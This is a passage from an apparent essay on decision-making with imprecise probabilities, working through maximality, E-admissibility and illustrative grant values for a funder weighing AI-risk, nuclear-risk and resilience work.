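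The range of expert opinion can also be wider than any one person's uncertainty ought to be. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists experts who put the probability of an AI catastrophe from 0% (Yann LeCun) to nearly 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). A set of probabilities that covered all their estimates would exclude almost nothing. It would also include a probability of exactly zero, which no amount of evidence could raise.

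The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the 2022 forecasts of experts and superforecasters on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and found no overall difference in accuracy. The result gives a funder no reason to discard either the experts' higher figures or the superforecasters' lower ones. Even if one group had been more accurate over those three years, that would be weak evidence that its forecasts for 2100 are better.

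A better method is to work back from each figure to the assumptions behind it and ask whether the evidence rules them out. This is fairly easy with the 2026 panel, because the median expert's estimate went from 2% to 10% when the assumed pace of progress changed. A funder who can't exclude either pace has a reason to keep both figures. A famous researcher's figure is harder to use when it comes without its assumptions. Axios notes that people inside AI companies sometimes say 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A funder who treated that figure as a precise credence would lose the uncertainty the speaker meant to convey.

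### Possible chances and permissible credences

One might decide how wide a credal set should be by asking what the objective chance of the catastrophe could be. In *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence*, Roger White (2010) calls the principle behind this approach the chance grounding thesis. On this thesis, only known chances justify a precise credence, and when the chances are unknown, a person's credences should cover every chance that the evidence does not rule out. White opposes credal sets and presents the thesis as the idea that seems to make them attractive.

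If facts about the technology already determine whether people can control advanced AI, the chance of catastrophe may be close to 0% or close to 100%, and nobody knows which. The funder's set would then have to run from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, which would make it useless.

Joyce defends sets but rejects the thesis. His urn of paired coins, described earlier, is a counterexample. The drawn coin's chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, so the thesis requires credences that cover the whole interval. But because the coins are paired, the right credence is exactly one half, even though the pairing doesn't rule out any of those chances.

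Neither AI nor nuclear war has such a symmetry, but evidence can still narrow a person's credences without excluding any chance. No nuclear weapon has been used in war for 81 years. If the chance of such use had been 5% each year, independently of other years, the probability of going that long without it would have been only 1.6%. With an annual chance of 1%, the probability would have been 44%. The record doesn't exclude 5%, so a funder who followed White's thesis would have to keep treating that figure as a possible credence. But anyone who began with an open mind about both figures should now put far more weight on 1%. AI has no comparable record, which is one reason its range stays wide.

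### Limits that nobody can place exactly

No fact makes 20% rather than 21% the right upper limit. Defenders of sets of probabilities admit this, and they can treat the limits as approximate.

Whether the approximation does any harm depends on the decision. In the simple example, the AI grant was better above a credence of 6% and the nuclear grant was better below it, so it made no difference whether the range began at 2% or 1.5%. It would matter if the lower limit fell somewhere between 5% and 7%. A limit of 5% would leave the grants unranked, a limit of 7% would rank the AI grant first, and the funder would have no grounds for choosing between those limits. The funder should then conclude that it is unclear whether the evidence ranks the grants, which is different from concluding that it clearly does not.

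Vague limits are also easy to adjust to get a preferred result. A funder who already favours AI work can raise the lower limit until AI work ranks higher, and one who would rather not decide can widen the range until neither option ranks above the other. The simplest precaution is to write down the limits, with the argument for each, before working out what any grant is worth.

### Why the two ranges belong together

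Separate ranges for AI and nuclear war would leave out how the two risks are related. They share causes. 80,000 Hours observes that tension between great powers makes them build more warheads and also makes war more likely. The same tension gives governments and companies a reason to hurry AI development. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026), in *AI for peace*, report on a Vatican meeting where Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders urged governments to halt both arms races.

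AI can also change the risk of nuclear war directly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes how the barriers to using machine learning in nuclear command and communications are falling. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) worry that present systems could speed up escalation in a crisis, overload leaders with information and amplify the blind spots in their judgement. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reaches a less alarming conclusion. In its simulations, which used AI models, nuclear first use tended to come when a side was about to lose a conventional war, and the escalation that followed often stayed limited. Simulated leaders are weak evidence about real ones, but the result illustrates how AI could make nuclear use more likely without making a civilisation-ending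 exchange more likely by the same proportion.

The effect of nuclear war on AI risk is more conjectural. A large war might destroy chip factories, power grids and data centres, delaying dangerous AI by decades. The approach of war might instead hasten it, if governments rushed military systems into service and dropped their precautions. A war could also change who builds advanced AI afterwards. One comment on *Nuclear weapons problem profile* mentions the possibility that slightly worse values end up locked into future AI systems. A funder should lower their estimate of AI risk in futures where a war comes first if they think the war would mainly delay AI, and raise it if they think it would mainly cause a rush.

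Because of these links, adding AI risk and nuclear risk together can count the same catastrophe twice. If an AI system in a command centre misreads a radar signal and a nuclear war follows, the war could be attributed to either cause. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel disagreed about attribution. Those who attributed most catastrophic risk to AI argued that it was becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without AI was hard to imagine. Others thought the dangers that don't involve AI were substantial in their own right. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. For choosing grants, the label matters less than which paths to catastrophe a grant would block. Keeping AI out of launch decisions would block the path in the radar example whether it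 is classed as AI risk or nuclear risk.

Each member of the credal set therefore has to be a complete and consistent view of how likely an AI catastrophe is, how likely a nuclear one is, how each affects the other, and what the grants would do.

### From a risk to the value of a grant

If an AI catastrophe and a nuclear catastrophe would cause the same loss, grants can be compared by multiplying each risk by the share of it that the grant removes. A grant that removes three millionths of a 20% risk lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.6 millionths. There is usually less evidence for the share than for the risk. Mogensen complained that evidence for the share was missing, and what has been published since is mostly expert judgement about policies.

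For nuclear risk, those judgements are at least specific. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a summary of the expert and forecaster survey, reports that respondents found a shared system for communication between states in a crisis the most promising measure. They considered two better-known ideas less promising, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first and an end to the US president's sole authority to launch them. An online presentation of the survey, also called *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, gives figures for failsafe reviews, in which nuclear-armed states search their own systems for ways a launch could happen by accident. Experts expected these reviews to reduce the risk of a catastrophe by 20%, and superforecasters expected a 10% reduction.

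Those percentages describe what would happen if states adopted the policy, but a grant only makes adoption a little more likely. If a grant raises the chance of adoption by one in 10,000, and the superforecasters are right that the policy would remove 10% of the risk, then the grant removes ten millionths of the risk. The 10% comes from the survey, but the one in 10,000 is invented. The Institute for Security and Technology has asked professional forecasters to estimate the chance that various confidence-building measures would succeed. Those estimates help with the missing figure, but they do not show how much a donor's money would raise that chance. The survey behind the 10% also asked about wars that kill 10 million people, and failsafe reviews might do more or less to prevent the much larger war that could be existential.

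There is less evidence on AI work. The nearest equivalent is the difference between the 2026 panel's two scenarios. If moving the world from rapid to slow progress cut the risk from 10% to 2%, it would remove four fifths of the risk. A grant that raised the probability of that shift by about one in 270,000 would remove three millionths. But the experts compared two worlds and did not estimate the effect of moving from one to the other. Progress might be slow because powerful AI turned out to be hard to build, and that world could be safer for reasons that no campaign or treaty would reproduce.

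The comparison also does not cover technical safety research, which tries to make AI systems controllable however quickly they arrive. In his interview with Patel, Christiano doubted that any single current approach had a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. His doubt is consistent with safety research being very valuable, since a field with no reliable method has much left to discover, but it is equally consistent with most of the money achieving nothing.

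A grant's effect also depends on what would happen without it. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A campaign for a restriction that governments would have imposed anyway removes no risk. Extra money can matter more where there is little funding, which somewhat favours nuclear work. 80,000 Hours estimates that about $1 billion a year is spent on nuclear security, but only about $30 million of it is philanthropic. If few donors have looked for good projects, some of the best may still be unfunded.

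The share can also be negative. 80,000 Hours warns of "a real risk of causing harm" in nuclear work. In one of its examples of how deterrence can fail, a strong missile defence sounds protective but could persuade a state that it would survive retaliation and might as well strike first. In AI, a technique that makes systems more dependable may also make them more profitable, and so bring more dangerous ones sooner. A grant that raises the risk by a given proportion does more damage when the risk is already high. If it raises a 20% risk by a millionth of that risk, it is worth −0.2 millionths, which is ten times as bad as the same proportional increase in a 2% risk.

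### Two functions and three grants

In the following example, both the risks and the effects of the grants are uncertain. All figures are illustrative. Two probability functions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, stand in for what would in practice be a larger credal set. The risks are of existential catastrophe by 2100, the three grants cost the same, and every catastrophe is equally bad.

Under *p*₁, AI advances quickly and the probability of an AI catastrophe is 0.20. Most of the danger comes from systems like those researchers can already study, so their work is fairly effective, and a grant removes three millionths of the risk. Nuclear risk is low, at 0.002, partly because an early transition to advanced AI leaves fewer years in which a nuclear war could decide humanity's future.

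Under *p*₂, AI progress is slow. The probability of an AI catastrophe is 0.02, and today's research is less relevant to the systems that would eventually cause it, so an AI grant removes only one millionth of that risk. The great powers spend the century enlarging their arsenals, and the probability of a nuclear catastrophe is 0.01. A nuclear grant removes ten millionths of the nuclear risk under both probability functions.

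| | *p*₁ | *p*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI catastrophe | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Share removed by the AI grant, in millionths | 3 | 1 |
| **Value of AI work** | **0.60** | **0.02** |
| Probability of nuclear catastrophe | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Share removed by the nuclear grant, in millionths | 10 | 10 |
| **Value of nuclear work** | **0.02** | **0.10** |
| **Value of general resilience work** | **0.05** | **0.05** |

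The values are in millionths of absolute probability. For example, AI work is worth 0.20 × 3 = 0.60 under *p*₁ and 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 under *p*₂.

AI is the more probable catastrophe under both functions, by a factor of 100 under *p*₁ and a factor of 2 under *p*₂, but the better grant differs between them. AI work is worth 30 times as much as nuclear work under *p*₁ and a fifth as much under *p*₂. The *p*₂ figure is a fifth because AI risk is twice as large as nuclear risk, but the AI grant removes only a tenth as large a share of its risk. A funder could therefore agree with every expert that AI is the greater danger and still be unable to say which grant to make. To match the nuclear grant under *p*₂, the AI grant would have to remove five millionths of the AI risk.

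General resilience work helps people survive and recover from many kinds of disaster, through preparations such as food that can grow with little sunlight or communications that work without the power grid. Its value would come to about 0.05 under both functions if it removed roughly 0.2 millionths of the AI risk and 4.6 millionths of the nuclear risk. A difference in that direction is plausible because stored food would help a great deal in a nuclear winter but little against a hostile superintelligence. Most of the value comes from the small effect on AI risk under *p*₁, where that risk is large, and from the larger effect on nuclear risk under *p*₂, even though that risk is small.

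The figures for the risks lie within the published ranges but don't span them. The 20% matches the concerned experts in the adversarial collaboration, and Christiano's statements suggest a higher figure. Raising it would only increase AI work's lead under *p*₁. The 2% is the panel's median for slow progress, applied to a somewhat different event, and the sceptics' 0.12% is far below it. A funder who finds the sceptics' case defensible needs to add a third function to the set, and if that function keeps nuclear risk at 0.01, AI is no longer the likelier catastrophe under every function. The nuclear figure of 0.01 is the weakest, as it is at the top of the published range. At 80,000 Hours' estimate of 0.01%, or 0.0001, nuclear work would be worth 0.001 instead of 0.10, and AI work would be better under both functions.

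The pairing of the risks matters as much as their size. Suppose the funder thinks that rivalry between great powers drives both dangers, so that the high AI risk goes with the high nuclear risk and the low with the low. AI work is then worth 0.60 and nuclear work 0.10 when both risks are high, and each is worth 0.02 when both are low. The range for each cause is unchanged, but nuclear work is now never better than AI work. A funder who can exclude neither the explanation based on rivalry nor the one based on the pace of AI has to keep both pairings in the set, including *p*₂, under which nuclear work is five times as good.

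## Applying maximality and E-admissibility

In the three-grant example, AI work is worth 0.60 under *p*₁ and 0.02 under *p*₂, nuclear work is worth 0.02 and 0.10, and resilience work is worth 0.05 under both. These and all later grant values are illustrative. The funder needs a rule for deciding which grants are permissible given these values. Maximality and E-admissibility are two long-established candidates, and *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) still lists both among the principal rules.

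### The two rules

Let *P* be the credal set and Eₚ(*f*) the expected value of option *f* under the probability function *p*. Under both rules, the funder should not choose *f* if an available option *g* has a higher expected value under every function in *P*. The rules differ in which other options they exclude.

- Maximality permits *f* if, for every alternative *g*, there is some *p* in *P* with Eₚ(*f*) ≥ Eₚ(*g*).
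- E-admissibility permits *f* if there is some *p* in *P* with Eₚ(*f*) ≥ Eₚ(*g*) for every alternative *g*.

An option is maximal if, for each rival, there is some probability function under which it does at least as well as that rival. The function can differ from rival to rival. An option is E-admissible if it does at least as well as every rival under a single function. Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal, but some maximal options are not E-admissible.

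Maximality and E-admissibility must agree when there are only two options, because each option has only one alternative, as Troffaes (2007) observes in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*. Someone choosing only between AI work and nuclear work therefore gets the same answer from either rule. The choice of rule starts to matter when a third grant is available.

Levi set out E-admissibility in his 1974 paper, though Troffaes also cites a 1952 article by the statistician I. J. Good for the idea. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999), Levi credits the word "maximal" to Amartya Sen, who used it in 1970 in his work on social choice. Peter Walley applied the word to sets of probability functions in his 1991 book on imprecise probabilities. The word "liberal" can cause confusion, because one author called maximal options optimal in the "liberal" sense,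 while Mogensen's "liberal rule" is E-admissibility.

### Applying the rules to the three grants

To apply maximality, the funder lists the options and computes the difference in expected value between each pair under every extreme point of the set, meaning every probability function that is not a mixture of others in the set. The funder then drops any option that some other option beats at every extreme point, and keeps the rest.

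Suppose the set consists of *p*₁, *p*₂ and every mixture of them, with weight *w* on *p*₁ and 1 − *w* on *p*₂. Its extreme points are *p*₁ and *p*₂.

| Difference in expected value | *p*₁ | *p*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| AI work minus nuclear work | +0.58 | −0.08 |
| AI work minus resilience work | +0.55 | −0.03 |
| Nuclear work minus resilience work | −0.03 | +0.05 |

Each row contains a plus and a minus, so no grant beats another under both functions, and maximality permits all three. The mixtures can't change this result, because the difference between two grants under a mixture is a weighted average of their differences under the two functions. A grant that beats another under both functions therefore also beats it under every mixture.

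E-admissibility also requires checking the mixtures. AI work is worth 0.60*w* + 0.02(1 − *w*), or 0.02 + 0.58*w*, and nuclear work is worth 0.10 − 0.08*w*. The mixing has to come after each risk is multiplied by its share removed. At *w* = 0.5, AI work is worth 0.31. Averaging the two AI risks (0.11) and the two shares removed (2 millionths) before multiplying would give only 0.22, because it leaves out that the grant removes a larger share of the risk where the risk is higher.

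| *w* | AI work | Nuclear work | Resilience work | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.050 | Nuclear |
| 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.096 | 0.050 | Nuclear |
| 0.121 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.050 | AI and nuclear tie |
| 0.20 | 0.136 | 0.084 | 0.050 | AI |
| 0.70 | 0.426 | 0.044 | 0.050 | AI |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.020 | 0.050 | AI |

The lines for AI and nuclear work cross where 0.66*w* = 0.08, at *w* = 0.121. Nuclear work is best below that point and AI work above it, so E-admissibility permits both. Resilience work beats AI work when *w* is below 0.052 and nuclear work when *w* is above 0.625, but it never beats both at once. Even at the crossing point, where the better of the other two grants is worth least, resilience work is worth 0.050 against 0.090, so E-admissibility excludes it. Resilience work would be the best of the three under the maximin rule that Mahtani discusses, often called gamma-maximin,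 because its lowest value is 0.05 and the others' is 0.02.

Testing E-admissibility only at the extreme points can wrongly exclude an option. A better resilience programme, worth 0.095 under both functions, would lose to AI work under *p*₁ and to nuclear work under *p*₂, so it would not be best at either extreme point. But it would be best when *w* is between about 0.063 and 0.129, so E-admissibility would permit it.

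### A split that beats resilience work

The original resilience grant also does worse than some mixes of AI and nuclear work, which pairwise comparison doesn't show. A funder who puts 25% of the money into AI work and 75% into nuclear work gets 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.165 under *p*₁ and 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.08 under *p*₂. Both figures are above 0.05, so this split beats resilience work under every function in the set, as does any other split that gives AI between 5.2% and 62.5%. If the funder can't divide the money, a lottery with the same proportions has the same expected value.

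This is an instance of a general theorem that Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003) prove in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, extending a result of Walley's. The theorem applies when there are finitely many states of the world and finitely many options, and the credal set is convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and either closed (it includes its whole boundary) or open (it includes none of it). If an option is not best or joint best under any function in the set, then some mixture of the options that are best or joint best under at least one function has a higher expected value than that option under every function in the set.

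The grants show why such a mixture exists. As *w* varies, the value of the best single grant has a minimum of 0.0903, at the crossing point. A split of 12.1% for AI and 87.9% for nuclear work is worth 0.0903 under both *p*₁ and *p*₂, and therefore for every *w*. Any option with a constant value below 0.0903 is always worse than that split.

The condition about boundaries rarely causes problems. Schervish and colleagues construct a case where the set of probabilities includes only part of its boundary and no mixture beats an option that is never best. A funder who writes "from 2% to 20%, inclusive" will not face this problem.

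Conversely, if an option is best under some probability function, no mixture of options can have a higher expected value under that function, because the mixture's expected value is an average of values that are no higher. Troffaes counts this as an advantage of E-admissibility, since maximality can permit an option even when a simple lottery has a higher expected value under every function in the set, though the lottery's outcome may still be worse.

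If the funder can choose any split, the two rules agree. Maximality then excludes resilience work, as E-admissibility does, because the 25/75 split is available. Walley thought it reasonable to assume that mixtures are available. Levi replied that such cases are the exception, and that if every mixture were always available, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. A foundation with a divisible budget is close to Walley's case, provided that half a grant does half as much good. A person choosing a career is closer to Levi's case, as is a donor whose whole gift would just cover the smallest workable project.

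Allowing splits gives the funder little direction, however. On the full set of mixtures, both rules permit every division between AI and nuclear work, from 0/100 to 100/0, and forbid moving even 1% of the money to resilience. That prohibition would disappear if resilience work were worth 0.0903 or more.

### Why the set has to include the mixtures

The 25/75 split is permissible under E-admissibility only because of a tie. At *w* = 0.121, AI work and nuclear work are each worth 0.0903, so any split between them is also worth 0.0903. Under every other function in the set, one of the two single grants is better than the 25/75 split.

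Now suppose the set contains only *p*₁ and *p*₂. Under *p*₁ the split is worth 0.165 and AI work 0.60. Under *p*₂ the split is worth 0.08 and nuclear work 0.10. The split is best under neither function, so E-admissibility forbids it, even though no other division of the money beats it under both. The theorem does not apply here because the set is not convex. Maximality permits the split whether or not the set includes mixtures of the two functions, since adding mixtures doesn't affect its comparisons. More generally, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane find in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* that choosing by E-admissibility distinguishes between any two different sets of probabilities.

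Levi requires the set to be convex, which would include the mixtures, while Schervish and colleagues call the issue controversial. A funder who can't exclude either fast or slow AI progress has no obvious ground for excluding a 12% credence in fast progress. But a mixture can lose a property that all the original functions share. Suppose an AI catastrophe and a nuclear catastrophe are independent under both functions. The probability of both is then 0.20 × 0.002 = 0.0004 under *p*₁ and 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 under *p*₂. An equal mixture gives 0.0003, but its risks for the two catastrophes are 0.11 and 0.006, so independence would require 0.11 × 0.006 = 0.00066. Under the mixture, one catastrophe is therefore evidence against the other. The mixtures still seem appropriate in this example, because *w* is simply the credence in fast progress. A funder who rejects them and follows E-admissibility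 has to put all the money into one cause or the other.

### Comparing differences instead of intervals

Options with overlapping ranges of expected value can still have a clear ranking, as the earlier pair of AI grants did. This can happen even when each option does better than the other in some states. Troffaes gives the example of a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, so its expected value is between 1.12 and 2.80. Another pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails, so its expected value is between 0.93 and 2.78. Switching from the first bet to the second gains 0.1 on heads and costs 0.3 on tails, which is worthwhile only if the probability of heads is above 0.75. Every probability function in the set puts it at 0.70 or lower, so the first bet has the higher expected value under all of them.

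In the grants example, suppose further study convinces the funder that fast AI progress deserves a weight of at least 0.2. The set then contains only the functions with *w* from 0.2 to 1. AI work beats nuclear work by 0.66*w* − 0.08, which ranges from 0.052 to 0.58, and beats resilience work by at least 0.086. Both rules therefore permit only AI work and rule out a split.

On this narrowed set, comparing the separate ranges happens to give the right answer, because AI work is worth between 0.136 and 0.60 and nuclear work only between 0.02 and 0.084. The ranges no longer settle the ranking if the funder is also unsure how valuable the future is. Suppose that avoiding either catastrophe is worth an unknown amount *V* between 1 and 1,000, and that each function in the set specifies both *w* and *V*. AI work is then worth between 0.136 and 600, and nuclear work between 0.02 and 84, so the top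 of the nuclear range is more than 600 times the bottom of the AI range. But no single function gives both of those values, because each function multiplies the value of both grants by the same *V*. AI work still ranks higher on every function, by at least 0.052*V*.

The argument assumes that *V* is the same for both causes. If a future saved from nuclear war were worth more than about 1.6 times as much as one saved from an AI catastrophe, nuclear work would be better at *w* = 0.2, and the funder would again have no ranking.

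Interval dominance does rely on separate ranges. It drops an option only if that option's highest expected value is below another option's lowest. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) calls it the most conservative of the standard rules and uses it to decide when a language model should commit to one answer. The rule's advantage is that it needs only the bounds for each option. It never removes anything that maximality would keep, so it's a safe first filter, but it keeps too much to serve as a final rule, since it would still permit nuclear work with *V* unknown.

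### Testing larger sets of options

With two functions and three grants, the calculations fit on a page. A real analysis might have dozens of options and a set that the funder describes with constraints, such as "the probability of an AI catastrophe is between 2% and 20%" or "an AI catastrophe is at least as likely as a nuclear one". Listing the extreme points of such a set can be impractical. According to *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information* (Utkin and Augustin, 2005), a set over *m* states can have as many as *m*! extreme points, which is over 3.6 million for ten states.

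Linear programming makes the list unnecessary. It finds the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum when the constraints are also weighted sums, and an expected value is a sum of payoffs weighted by probabilities. To test whether *g* beats *f* under maximality, the program finds the smallest value of Eₚ(*g*) − Eₚ(*f*) across the set of probability functions. If that value is above zero, *g* has the higher expected value under every probability function in the set, and the funder drops *f*. Each ordered pair of options needs its own program, so *n* options need up to *n*² − *n* programs, which is 6 for three grants and 380 for twenty.

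Checking E-admissibility takes only one program per option. For each option, Utkin and Augustin test whether any probability function satisfies all the constraints on the set and makes that option at least as good as every rival. Their program maximises the sum of the state probabilities, capped at 1, and the option is E-admissible exactly when the sum reaches 1. In the running example, resilience work would fail this test because *w* would have to be both below 0.052 and above 0.625.

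Later work has mostly made maximality faster to check. In *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions*, Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019) first pick any function in the set and sort the options by their expected value under it. The top option is maximal because it is best under that function. Each other option needs to be compared only with those ranked above it, since a lower-ranked option can't beat it under every function in the set. This halves the maximum number of programs, from 380 to 190 for twenty options. The method also stops each program once the sign of the answer is clear, since only the sign matters. In tests on random problems with up to 256 options and 64 states, it was faster than two earlier algorithms in every scenario. Filtering by interval dominance first did not make it faster.

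To apply both rules, *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) suggests finding the maximal options first, then running the E-admissibility program only on those. Someone who can't write down constraints on probabilities might start from choices instead. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) takes judgements that certain options should lose to certain others and keeps the probability functions that fit them.

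All of these programs need states that the decision does not influence, an assumption that Troffaes makes explicit. "An AI catastrophe happens" can't be one of the states, because the grant is supposed to make it less likely. The funder has to use facts that the grant doesn't affect, such as whether AI progress is fast and whether the research would prevent a catastrophe if someone funded it.

### When the menu changes

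Under both rules, the funder may initially choose either AI work or the existing nuclear grant. Suppose a second nuclear fund then opens, worth 0.03 under *p*₁ and 0.12 under *p*₂. It is worth more than the old grant under both functions, so both rules now exclude the old grant. AI work remains permissible because it is still the best option when *w* is above about 0.149.

This could not happen with precise credences. Two options that are both best under a single function must be equally good, so a new option that beats one also beats the other. Sen calls the corresponding requirement condition β, and both rules violate it. The violation seems right for unranked options. The new fund is a better way to do nuclear work, but that doesn't affect how nuclear work compares with AI work.

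E-admissibility also violates a second requirement, which Levi calls property γ. It says that an option permissible in each of several menus should remain permissible in the combined menu. If only AI and resilience work are available, the funder may choose resilience, which is better when *w* is below 0.052. The funder may also choose resilience if only nuclear and resilience work are available, since it is better when *w* is above 0.625. But when all three are available, resilience work is not permissible. Maximality satisfies property γ because it compares options in pairs.

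Levi did not regard the violation as a fault. An option is E-admissible only if some probability function one still takes seriously makes it best, and adding a rival can leave no such function. He thought ignoring the sizes of the differences was the greater danger. His example has two bets on opposite outcomes, each of which wins $55 or loses $45, and the option of not betting. The probability of either outcome could be anything from 0 to 1. Whatever the probability, one of the bets has an expected value of at least $5, so refusing both is never best. He then lowers every payoff from the bets by $10, so each wins $45 or loses $55. Refusing is now best whenever the probability is between 0.45 and 0.55. E-admissibility forbids refusing in the first case and permits it in the second. Maximality permits it in both, because in neither case does any option beat another under every function.

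The resilience grant illustrates the same insensitivity. It is permissible under maximality at any constant value of at least 0.02, but under E-admissibility only if that value is at least 0.0903. On an undivided menu, a programme worth 0.025 would be permissible under maximality, even though the 25/75 lottery would be worth more than three times as much under every function.

In *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) propose a compromise that permits an option that is never best only if the probability functions under which it matches its various rivals are close enough together, by a standard the decision-maker sets. Resilience work matches one rival only when *w* is below 0.052 and the other only when *w* is above 0.625, so only a very loose standard would permit it. They also suggest measuring how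 much of the set supports each E-admissible option. Here AI work is best on about 88% of the range of *w*, and nuclear work on the other 12%. Those percentages are lengths, though, and a funder who read them as the chance that each grant is best would be assuming, without any reason, that all values of *w* in the range are equally likely.

### Mogensen's case for maximality

Mogensen concedes that it looks odd to permit an option that no function in the set ranks first. He still prefers maximality on balance, partly because of an experiment Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People choose between a bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn and one that pays $100 if a black ball is drawn. They then choose between $100 bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Many choose red the first time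 and "black or yellow" the second, each time picking the bet with a known chance of winning.

No single probability function strictly favours both bets in the common pattern. Let *b* be the probability of black, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3. If *b* is below 1/3, red is the better bet in the first choice, but "red or yellow" is the better bet in the second, because its probability of 1 − *b* is more than the 2/3 for "black or yellow". If *b* is above 1/3, both comparisons reverse. Mogensen concludes that maximality permits the common pattern and E-admissibility does not. This gives anyone who thinks the pattern is reasonable a reason to favour maximality.

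The argument is less decisive than it looks, because it requires a single probability function to support both choices. Taken separately, each choice has only two options, and maximality and E-admissibility always agree in such cases. E-admissibility permits red in the first choice because *b* might be below 1/3, and "black or yellow" in the second because *b* might be above 1/3. Levi also lets people choose among E-admissible options by their minimum expected value, which here produces the common pattern.

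Treating the two choices as one plan does not clearly help Mogensen either. The common plan has expected winnings of $100 whatever *b* is. Betting on red and then on "red or yellow" is worth more if *b* is below 1/3, and betting on black and then on "black or yellow" is worth more if *b* is above 1/3. If *b* is exactly 1/3, every plan is worth $100, so the common plan ties for best. E-admissibility therefore permits it if ties count, as they do in the definition above. But no single probability function makes the common choice strictly better both times.

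In his second argument, he suggests that a person's preference between two options should not depend on what else is available. E-admissibility breaks this requirement, for example when the availability of nuclear work determines whether the funder may choose resilience over AI work. This gives maximality an advantage for anyone who wants permissions to follow from a stable set of pairwise preferences. Levi would deny that permissions must follow from such preferences, since on his view the evidence leaves the options unranked, and so there is no underlying preference for the other available options to change.

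Elga's two bets don't separate the rules, because both rules allow a person to refuse each bet in turn. Mogensen accepts this as a drawback of maximality but thinks that rules which avoid it have worse ones. He also likes that maximality doesn't create a preference between options that the evidence leaves unranked, a point he credits to Bradley and Steele. Any other rule that bases permissions on pairwise preferences, and those preferences on expected values, will sometimes require a person to prefer one option to another even though some probability function in their set doesn't give the first a higher expected value.

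He claims only that we cannot rule out maximality, and that we should therefore avoid conclusions inconsistent with it. The second step is demanding, because a funder who found E-admissibility much more plausible could reasonably act on it and turn down resilience work, just as people act on other views they hold without certainty. The funder doesn't need to choose between the rules when comparing AI work with nuclear work, because both rules permit either grant on the full set of mixtures, and both require AI work once *w* is at least 0.2.

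## Testing whether AI and nuclear work are incomparable

Both rules let the funder choose either AI work or nuclear work when *w*, the weight on fast AI progress, could be anything from 0 to 1. Before concluding that the grants are incomparable, the funder should check for other explanations. The grants might be exactly equal, it might be unclear whether the evidence ranks them, or the analysis might be unfinished.

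### Making one grant slightly better

Suppose the nuclear organisation finds a way to do 10% more with the same money.

| | *p*₁ | *p*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| AI work | 0.600 | 0.020 |
| Nuclear work | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| Nuclear work, 10% better | 0.022 | 0.110 |

The improved nuclear grant is better than the old one under every function in the set, but it is still much worse than AI work under *p*₁, so the funder still cannot rank it against AI work. By contrast, a funder with a precise credence of *w* = 0.121 values the AI grant and the old nuclear grant equally, at 0.0903. The improvement raises the nuclear grant's value to 0.0993, so this funder prefers it to the AI grant.

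The philosopher Joseph Raz called this insensitivity to improvements the "mark of incommensurability", as Francis and Gustafsson (2025) note in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. The test assumes that any improvement breaks a tie, which isn't always true of people's preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but who likes three lumps better than one. Adding two lumps to the one-lump cup improves it, but the drinker is still indifferent between it and the two-lump cup. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact conditions under which such tests reveal an incomplete ranking. This problem doesn't arise with the grants, because each function gives them numerical values and any difference between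 those values counts.

### How large an improvement it would take

AI work does worst against nuclear work under *p*₂, where it is worth 0.02 and nuclear work is worth 0.10. It would have to become more than five times as effective to be better than nuclear work under every function, since at exactly five times the two would tie under *p*₂. Nuclear work does worst against AI work under *p*₁, where it is worth 0.02 and AI work is worth 0.60, so it would have to become more than 30 times as effective to be better under every function.

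A funder who wants a ranking is therefore more likely to get one by looking for exceptional AI projects, since it is easier to believe that one project is five times as good as another than that it is 30 times as good. Different risk estimates could also produce a ranking. If the nuclear risk under *p*₂ were below 0.002 instead of 0.01, AI work would be better under every probability function, and many published estimates are below 0.002. For nuclear work to be better under every function, the AI risk under *p*₁ would have to fall from 20% to less than 0.7%. AI work is still not the better choice on the current estimates, because maximality requires it to be better under every function.

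New evidence could also settle the ranking by ruling out every value of *w* below 0.121, where the two grants tie. How strong the evidence must be depends on the lowest credence in the set. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of fast progress by the ratio of its probability if progress is fast to its probability if progress is slow. To raise the lowest credence above 0.121, this ratio must be about 2.6 if that credence starts at 0.05, and about 14 if it starts at 0.01. If it starts at exactly zero, no evidence can raise it.

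### Vague rankings and unfinished analysis

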